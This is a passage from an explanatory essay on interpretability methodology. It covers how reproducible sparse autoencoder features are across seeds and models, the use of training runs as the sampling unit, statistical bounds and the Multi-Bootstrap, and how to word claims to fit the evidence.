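Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42%. After they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

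SAEs with more features had less overlap between runs, as did SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with just 15 features five times and found that 93% of the features matched on average.

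An SAE can reconstruct a layer accurately long before its features stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of activity from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one variant of TopK, 2% of features were strictly matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the fully trained SAE's. Short training might also explain why *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of features across SAE seeds, though that study also required matched features to be each other's nearest neighbours.

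### Estimating the stability of one feature

An overall percentage doesn't tell a researcher whether a particular feature would recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore estimated a probability for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, chose one as the anchor, and counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to each anchor feature. The estimate is

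p̂_i = X_i / 95

where X_i is the count for feature i. They call a feature stable if p̂_i is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By this standard 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

Two or three extra seeds give a much rougher estimate of how often a feature recurs. A feature that recurs in 70% of runs has a 49% chance of appearing in both of two extra runs, so it will often look fully stable.

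To find out which features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some from the SAE's reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The training objective suggests a reason. A direction that removes a lot of error lowers the loss from almost any starting point, so most runs will find it. When several sets of directions reduce the error about equally, the set a run learns depends on its starting weights, and no single direction in that set matters much. However, these tests measure the average effect on ordinary text, so a feature that responds only to a rare backdoor trigger would look unimportant. An auditor shouldn't dismiss such a feature for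 being unstable.

A feature with a convincing description may not recur in other runs. Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features with good automatic explanations, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features recurred, but their automatic explanations could still score highly.

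Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE types on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 12% | 50% |
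| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 4% | 60% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable, but it reconstructed the layer less well than the TopK SAE with 80 active features, even though it used more active features. The JumpReLU SAE matched that TopK SAE's reconstruction and had fewer unstable features. More training improved stability only up to a point, and in the main TopK setting about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

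A researcher with only one SAE can still make a reasonable guess about which features would recur in other runs. Lim and colleagues predicted this stability from six measurements of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. The team was surprised to find that features with closer neighbours recurred more often.

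Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. This suggests that the matches are not just nearby directions that crowding in the other SAE made easy to find. However, all the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so reshuffling the data might lower the agreement.

### How a subspace can recur without its features

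Suppose one SAE learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every cosine between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no features match. Yet both sets span the same space, and if the model's activity spreads evenly in all directions within it, they reconstruct that activity equally well.

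Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of the same data will converge on the same features as the data grow if four conditions hold. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must represent that objective well, training must find the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features, in any order. The two sets of axes break the fourth condition, and more data would not help.

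Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features spanned a space with fewer dimensions than stable ones did, and the main directions of that space in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs well. To test whether such a space could cause instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane recurred in about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 recurred in almost every run.

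The artificial data show that this mechanism can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The real subspace is also large, with an effective dimension (a measure of how many directions the features use) of about 60% of the layer's width. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. Anyone who claims that a subspace recurs should therefore compare the overlap with that of random subspaces of the same dimension.

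### Similar directions with different effects

Two features can point the same way and still be active on different tokens, so removing them may change the model's output differently. Li (2026) tested this in the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a feature found by one sparse autoencoder, separately removed its match from another autoencoder trained on the same layer, and compared the changes in the network's output. The second removal counted as reproducing the first if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

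Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and SAE width. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7 failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

The same error, measured at the layer where the SAEs operate, has a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across tokens, and r is the strength of the second feature relative to the first. When the strengths are equal, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90 give an error of 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, above the limit of 0.25. Even at the most favourable relative strength, a pair passes only if the product of c and ρ is at least 0.87. In each setting, the layer error wrongly predicted the result at the output for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore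 too loose a standard for claims about what removing a feature will do.

### Features in a retrained model

Cosine similarity can compare two feature directions only if both are expressed in the same coordinates. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model share that model's coordinates, but the activations of separately trained models may differ by a rotation. To match features across such models, researchers must either find the rotation before comparing directions or compare which inputs activate each feature.

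Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, tried the first approach on nine runs of Pythia-70M and reported the results in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, and a preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026). McCann trained an SAE on one run and applied it to the others. Its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers, where a negative score means it did worse than always predicting the average. McCann then fed the same text to both models and found the rotation that best aligned their activity. This rotation raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random, as expected if each run's coordinates are arbitrary.

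These scores don't establish McCann's conclusion that features are universal up to a rotation. In a test on a much smaller model, random noise with the same average and the same correlations between units as the real activity scored 0.94 to 0.98. A good reconstruction may therefore show only that two layers have a similar overall shape, not that their individual features match. McCann also compared when the features were active, and the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44.

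McCann's SAEs also had very similar decoder directions before any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, since Lim and colleagues found no matches after rotating one set of features. The directions may be similar because the SAEs started from the same seed and stayed close to their starting weights. They were trained on only about 65,000 tokens, while Ghosh and colleagues used 5 million and found strict matches for 2% of features.

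Better evidence comes from *Towards Universality* (2024), a peer-reviewed study that compared when features are active, which requires no rotation. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M, recorded their activations on a million tokens, and found the feature in another set of SAEs that correlated most strongly with each one.

| What differs from the original SAEs | Average best correlation |
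|---|---|
| SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Model seed | 0.76 |
| Architecture (Mamba, which replaces attention with a running memory) | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE produced a shortfall from perfect correlation about four fifths as large as the one in the second row. Retraining the model seems to lower the correlation only a little further, at least on average. But this result comes from one pair of model seeds, and correlations varied between features. Features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple ones that respond to single tokens, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The Mamba figure may also be slightly inflated, because Mamba's 24 layers offered twice as many candidate matches as Pythia's 12.

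The arrangement of features may also recur across models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from different models by their activations and compared the geometry of the paired features using measures that, like CKA, ignore rotation. In the middle layers, the geometry was much more similar than under random pairings. However, they kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens, so the result applies to features that already had a plausible counterpart.

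Researchers can also train one SAE on several models, so that each feature has the same index in all of them. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median correlation between models of 0.89 for these shared features, compared with 0.44 for features matched between separately trained SAEs. This suggests that separate SAEs miss much of what models have in common. However, a shared SAE may favour common features, so it is a poor way to estimate how much two models differ.

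### Direction, subspace or function

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on layer 4 of Pythia-14M and finds that feature 812 is active on adjectives that modify a noun. The number 812 identifies the feature only within that SAE, so the claim needs to be about something other than the number.

| What the claim asserts | Where it can apply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A direction in layer 4 marks modifiers | This trained model | SAEs with new seeds find the direction again |
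| A subspace of layer 4 carries information about modifiers | This trained model | SAEs with new seeds find the subspace again, with more overlap than chance |
| Some feature is active on modifiers and helps link them to nouns | Any run where a researcher tests it | A feature in that run is active on the same words, and removing it has the same effect |

For editing or steering one weight file, it hardly matters whether another SAE would have found the same direction, as long as changing the activity along it reliably changes the output. If the direction doesn't recur across SAE seeds, a researcher should test whether its subspace does before calling it one of the model's own units.

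A claim about retrained models should describe what a feature does, because directions from one run mean little in another run's coordinates, and even a matched direction may have a different effect. To test such a claim, the researcher could train several SAEs on each of several Pythia-14M seeds, look for features that are active on the same modifiers, and remove those features to see whether the model still links "brown" to "fox".

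## How far a finding may be extended beyond the runs studied

Suppose a researcher finds noun phrase heads in Pythia-14M, decides what would count as such heads in other runs before testing any, and then finds them in all nine further runs tested. The reference class is every network that the same recipe could produce with new starting weights and new batches, and nobody will ever train more than a few of these networks. The researcher needs to know what can be concluded about the rest from these nine results.

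Few studies test whether their findings hold beyond the runs they examined. *Position* (2026), a paper urging the field to study training itself, points out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, we usually don't know whether it also exists in a model trained from another seed, the next larger model, or an earlier checkpoint.

### The run as the unit of sampling

The sample size here is the number of training runs, because each run is one separate draw from the population. Pythia-14M has 24 heads, but within a run they share a random initialization, train on the same batches and adapt to one another, so together they count as one draw. Using more prompts measures the same network more precisely but doesn't add draws.

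Suppose a score for noun phrase tracking has a standard deviation of σ_run between runs and σ_prompt between prompts. If we test n runs on the same m prompts, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ_run²/n + σ_prompt²/m)

Suppose σ_run is 0.1 and σ_prompt is 0.3. Testing one run on 900 prompts gives an error of 0.10, almost all of it from variation between runs, and adding more prompts can't bring it below that. Testing nine runs on the same 100 prompts also takes 900 tests, but gives an error of 0.045. With only one run, the researcher also can't estimate σ_run. Counting the prompts alone would suggest an error of 0.01, ten times too small.

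*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five other networks of the same architecture, which share one recipe and differ from one another only in their seed. For the task of naming Mary as the person who gets the drink, it measured every combination of the 14 most influential attention heads, 16,384 in all, on 2,048 pairs of prompts. All six networks were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needs three heads, while two are enough in each of the other five. The thousands of prompts make the result for each network secure, but the paper provides only six observations of how many heads this architecture needs, and five of them come from one recipe.

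### When every run has the mechanism

Let p be the share of runs in the class that lack the mechanism. The chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true share of runs without the mechanism were any higher, the chance that all n runs would have it would be less than 5%.

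| Runs tested, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share lacking it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 6% |

If every run studied has a feature, it takes 59 runs to bound the share of runs lacking it below 5%, and 299 to bound it below 1%. All nine Pythia-14M runs had noun phrase heads, but more than a quarter of all such runs could still lack them. This is a worst case, not an estimate, since we would also see nine out of nine if every run had them. If one of the nine had lacked them, the bound would rise to 43%.

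Some mechanisms are missing from some runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. In one task, the model sees a sequence that ends in 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and must predict the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, including the two 410M runs whose loss spiked. With ten successes in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would fail is 26% at each of these two sizes.

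The ability appeared abruptly, when several heads learned the attention patterns it requires. Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint that solved a task and copied the attention patterns of 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint, which recovered most of the gain. The small models that failed therefore probably lack the mechanism, and a finding from Pythia-410M would hold for only some seeds of the smallest models.

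The bound holds only for independent draws from one recipe. Fine-tuned versions of one base model count as a single draw. Runs that use different seeds but the same data order support a claim only about that order. If a developer throws away failed runs, the claim covers only runs that the developer would keep. The run in which the researcher first found the mechanism should not count, because nobody would be testing the claim if that run had lacked it. If the mechanism was found in one of ten Pythia-14M runs, the other nine can test the claim.

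The formula also assumes that the test for the mechanism is always correct. Suppose the test is positive for 20% of the networks that lack noun phrase heads, perhaps because it uses the best score among 24 heads and one of them usually scores fairly well. Nine positive results then give a bound of 0.28/0.8, or 35%. Running the same test on untrained networks would roughly estimate this error rate.

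### The Multi-Bootstrap

Many findings are amounts, such as how far a score falls when someone disables the noun phrase heads. For an average of this kind, Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the error due to the choice of runs and the choice of test examples together. It repeatedly draws new samples from the results already in hand:

1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each test example and a column for each run.
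2. Draw as many columns as there are runs, at random and with replacement, so that one run may appear twice and another not at all.
3. Draw as many rows as there are examples in the same way.
4. Average the results where the chosen rows and columns meet.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times. The spread of these averages around the original one estimates the error.

The method for comparing two conditions depends on whether the runs are paired. They are paired if the researcher applies an intervention to every run and measures it before and after. Each repetition then uses the same runs and examples for both conditions and takes the difference. Two sets of unrelated runs, such as Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M, are unpaired, so each repetition draws runs separately for each set but still uses the same examples for both. In both cases, the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the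 wrong sign.

Three invented runs show why pairing matters.

| Run | Score, intact | Score, heads disabled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.12 |

If we resample only the runs, the paired method always gives a fall of 0.08 to 0.12. The unpaired method sometimes compares run 2 with the heads intact to run 3 with the heads disabled, which gives a rise of 0.18. The runs differ from one another much more than disabling the heads changes any of them, so ignoring the pairs would hide a consistent effect.

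Sellam and colleagues used both forms to study gender bias in BERT. They briefly trained each of their 25 runs further on text in which they had randomly swapped "he" and "she", then measured how closely the model's links between pronouns and 60 occupations matched US employment figures. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original runs and from 0.0 to 0.4 after the extra training. Someone who compared one original run with the further-trained version of another could easily have found that the extra training increased bias. Comparing each run with its own further-trained version showed an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

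They also trained 25 new runs on the altered text from the start. The correlation was again lower, by 0.064 on average, but the unpaired method gave a p-value of 0.132. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. The run is therefore the unit of analysis for a claim about a training recipe, but a claim that extends beyond the sentences tested also has to account for the choice of sentences.

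If each base run has several fine-tuned versions, the method resamples the base runs and averages over the versions of each. Its mathematical guarantee applies when there are many runs and many examples, and with five runs it gives only a rough idea of the error. It fails when every run gives the same result. Resampling nine runs that all have noun phrase heads always gives nine runs that have them, so the estimated error is zero. For such results, the bound of 28% is the right figure.

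### Averages that describe no run

An average summarises a set of runs well only if most of them are near it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. The training questions fit both of two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "the unicorn that can sing does move", the first rule gives "does the unicorn that can sing move" and the second "can the unicorn that sing does move". On test sentences where the rules give different questions, a network following the first rule scores 100% and one following the second scores 0%.

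Networks with three layers clustered around 70%. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, while some scored 0%. If seven in ten six-layer runs had learned the first rule, the two sizes would have the same average, but no six-layer network would score near it. The split also appeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the all-or-nothing scoring did not create it. The ordinary training loss did not show the split, since its distribution across 80 seeds had a single smooth peak.

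Such splits can make a gradual change look like a threshold. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add long numbers, each from a different seed. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size could conclude that a network needs a certain number of parameters to learn a mechanism, when larger networks are only more likely to learn it.

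A study with only a few seeds can miss a split between groups of runs. If 20% of runs belong to the smaller group, a sample of three has a 51% chance of including none of them. It is therefore better to publish the result for every run, along with the share of runs that have the mechanism and its strength in those runs, than to publish only an average. Trott suspects a similar split in Pythia-14M, whose 1-back heads form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, so an average layer number would describe neither group.

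When full reruns take too much compute, researchers can study part of the variation by rerandomizing only some layers. Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model, and trained 80 such versions on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The versions split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Because the versions shared most of their starting weights, the experiment shows that such a split can occur, but not how often it would occur across full reruns.

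### An effect at 3 billion parameters that changed sign

The same problem also affects larger models. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, September 2026) studied a short warm-up in which a model learns to match brackets for 500 steps before it sees any ordinary text. Earlier work had found that this helps and had attributed the benefit to a head start in grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained most of their models once, but for one 3-billion-parameter setting they trained three seeds with the warm-up and three without. Each new seed changed both the starting weights and the data order.

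| Effect of the warm-up | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks (percentage points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test (percentage points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Loss when repeating a list of nouns (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The warm-up on matching brackets improved grammar by almost a point in seed 3 but did slight harm in seed 1, so studies that trained only one of these seeds might have reported opposite effects. Neither result means much, because the grammar scores of the three models without the warm-up already differed by 1.6 points. The gain on general benchmarks is far more believable because it was nearly the same in every seed, and those scores differed by only 0.5 points without the warm-up.

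The third row is the most instructive. For settings with a single run, Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged each effect over six checkpoints and called a gain stable if the average exceeded the standard deviation between those checkpoints. On the list of nouns, seed 1 easily passed this test, with an average gain of 0.073 and a standard deviation of 0.024, but seed 2 showed the opposite effect. Checkpoints from one run share a history, so agreement between them doesn't show that separate runs would agree.

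Single runs of different recipes can together provide evidence for a general effect. With the warm-up, loss on the noun lists fell in all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four data mixtures. If the warm-up did nothing and the 12 comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. Yamaguchi and colleagues base their explanation, that the warm-up teaches models to find things earlier in a text, on this pattern and not on the 3-billion-parameter setting alone.

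### Objections to seeking general findings

Even if interpretability only has to describe the few models that matter, as some researchers may argue, a finding about one model still has to extend beyond the prompts that produced it. Trott therefore concedes slightly too much in granting that generality is not a concern for researchers with this aim. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits for 32 variants of four tasks in three models. The variants differed in features such as topic or the use of the passive voice, and circuits found on one variant often failed on another variant of the same task. For a claim about one model, the proper unit of sampling is the prompt, so the researcher needs a reference class of prompts instead of runs.

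Using software to search every new model, as a second objection proposes, would still rely on a general claim, that a method that worked on earlier models will work on the new one. The model organisms that showed the same behaviour but differed in how easily the tools exposed it are a reason to doubt this. The search just described was automatic, but its results still depended on which variant of the task someone had given it. Trott adds that a theory of which models share a mechanism would itself be a measure of progress. Such a theory would let researchers predict where a circuit will turn up, instead of only searching for it.

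The strongest objection is the amount of compute required. One 3-billion-parameter run took Yamaguchi and colleagues about 1,136 chip-hours. At that size, the 59 runs needed for a bound below 5% would take about 67,000 chip-hours, which is far more than most academic groups have available, though tiny compared with the compute used to train a frontier model.

Some designs need less compute, but each requires an assumption that may be false. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) examines three of them. Experiments on small models assume that the result carries over to large ones, which only further experiments at the larger size can check. They also can't reveal anything about abilities that small models lack. Comparisons of published models face the problem already seen with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, which differ in several ways at once. Designs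 that compare different parts of the data within one run assume that those parts don't affect one another, and they can't show how much the result would change in a second run.

A broad claim from one run is still risky, so a researcher with only one run should limit the claim to that run. Public suites let many researchers study the same repeated runs without training their own, and small networks take little compute to train repeatedly. The 200 addition networks that Zhao and colleagues trained at one size took at most 1,200 chip-hours in total, about as much as one of the 3-billion-parameter runs.

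### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

Some parts of a finding usually extend to more runs than others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing what stays the same across seeds and other conditions, then reconsidering whether the original description was at the right level. For example, another run may use the same procedure but carry it out with differently numbered attention heads. However, a looser description fits more runs partly because it rules out less, so before adopting one, a researcher should be able to name a result that would contradict it.

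The table gives wordings for the noun phrase heads, from the narrowest claim to the broadest. The results in them are invented.

| What the claim covers | Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | "In this weight file, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 link adjectives to nouns in sentences of these kinds." | A checksum, and causal tests on sentences not used to find the heads |
| One run | "In this run, the heads do so from step 2,000 to the end." | The same tests at many checkpoints |
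| One recipe | "All nine further runs have such heads in layer 3 or 4, so at most 28% of runs lack them (95% confidence)." | Independent seeds, a criterion fixed beforehand, and causal tests in every run |
| Related recipes | "Such heads appear in most runs at each of these five sizes and on both datasets." | Several seeds for every combination of size and dataset, with separate results for each |
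| Several model families | "Six of the seven families examined have such heads." | Several runs or models from each family, and an account of how the researcher chose the families |
| All models of a kind | "Transformers trained on English develop such heads." | The evidence above, a reason why training should produce them, and a serious search for exceptions |

Even the extensions in the first two rows can fail. In one language model that *Same behavior, different mechanism* followed through training, the number of heads needed for the task went from two to three and back to two during the second half of the run. A claim about how many heads the finished network needs would have been false of the same network some thousands of steps earlier.

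Further down the table, the unit of sampling changes. For a claim about model families, fifty runs of Pythia count as a sample of one family. Five families that all have the mechanism would give a bound of 45% if they were independent draws, but they are not, because developers copy one another's designs and train on much of the same web text. Listing the families examined is more honest than attaching a percentage to them.

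No number of runs can establish the claim in the last row, and one exception is enough to refute it. GPT-2 small uses three heads for that task, so it is false that every accurate network of its architecture uses two. Some universal claims about transformers can be proved from the architecture alone, such as the claim that the order of heads within a layer makes no difference to a standard transformer's output. But a network has to learn noun phrase heads, and nobody has a comparable proof that training must produce them.
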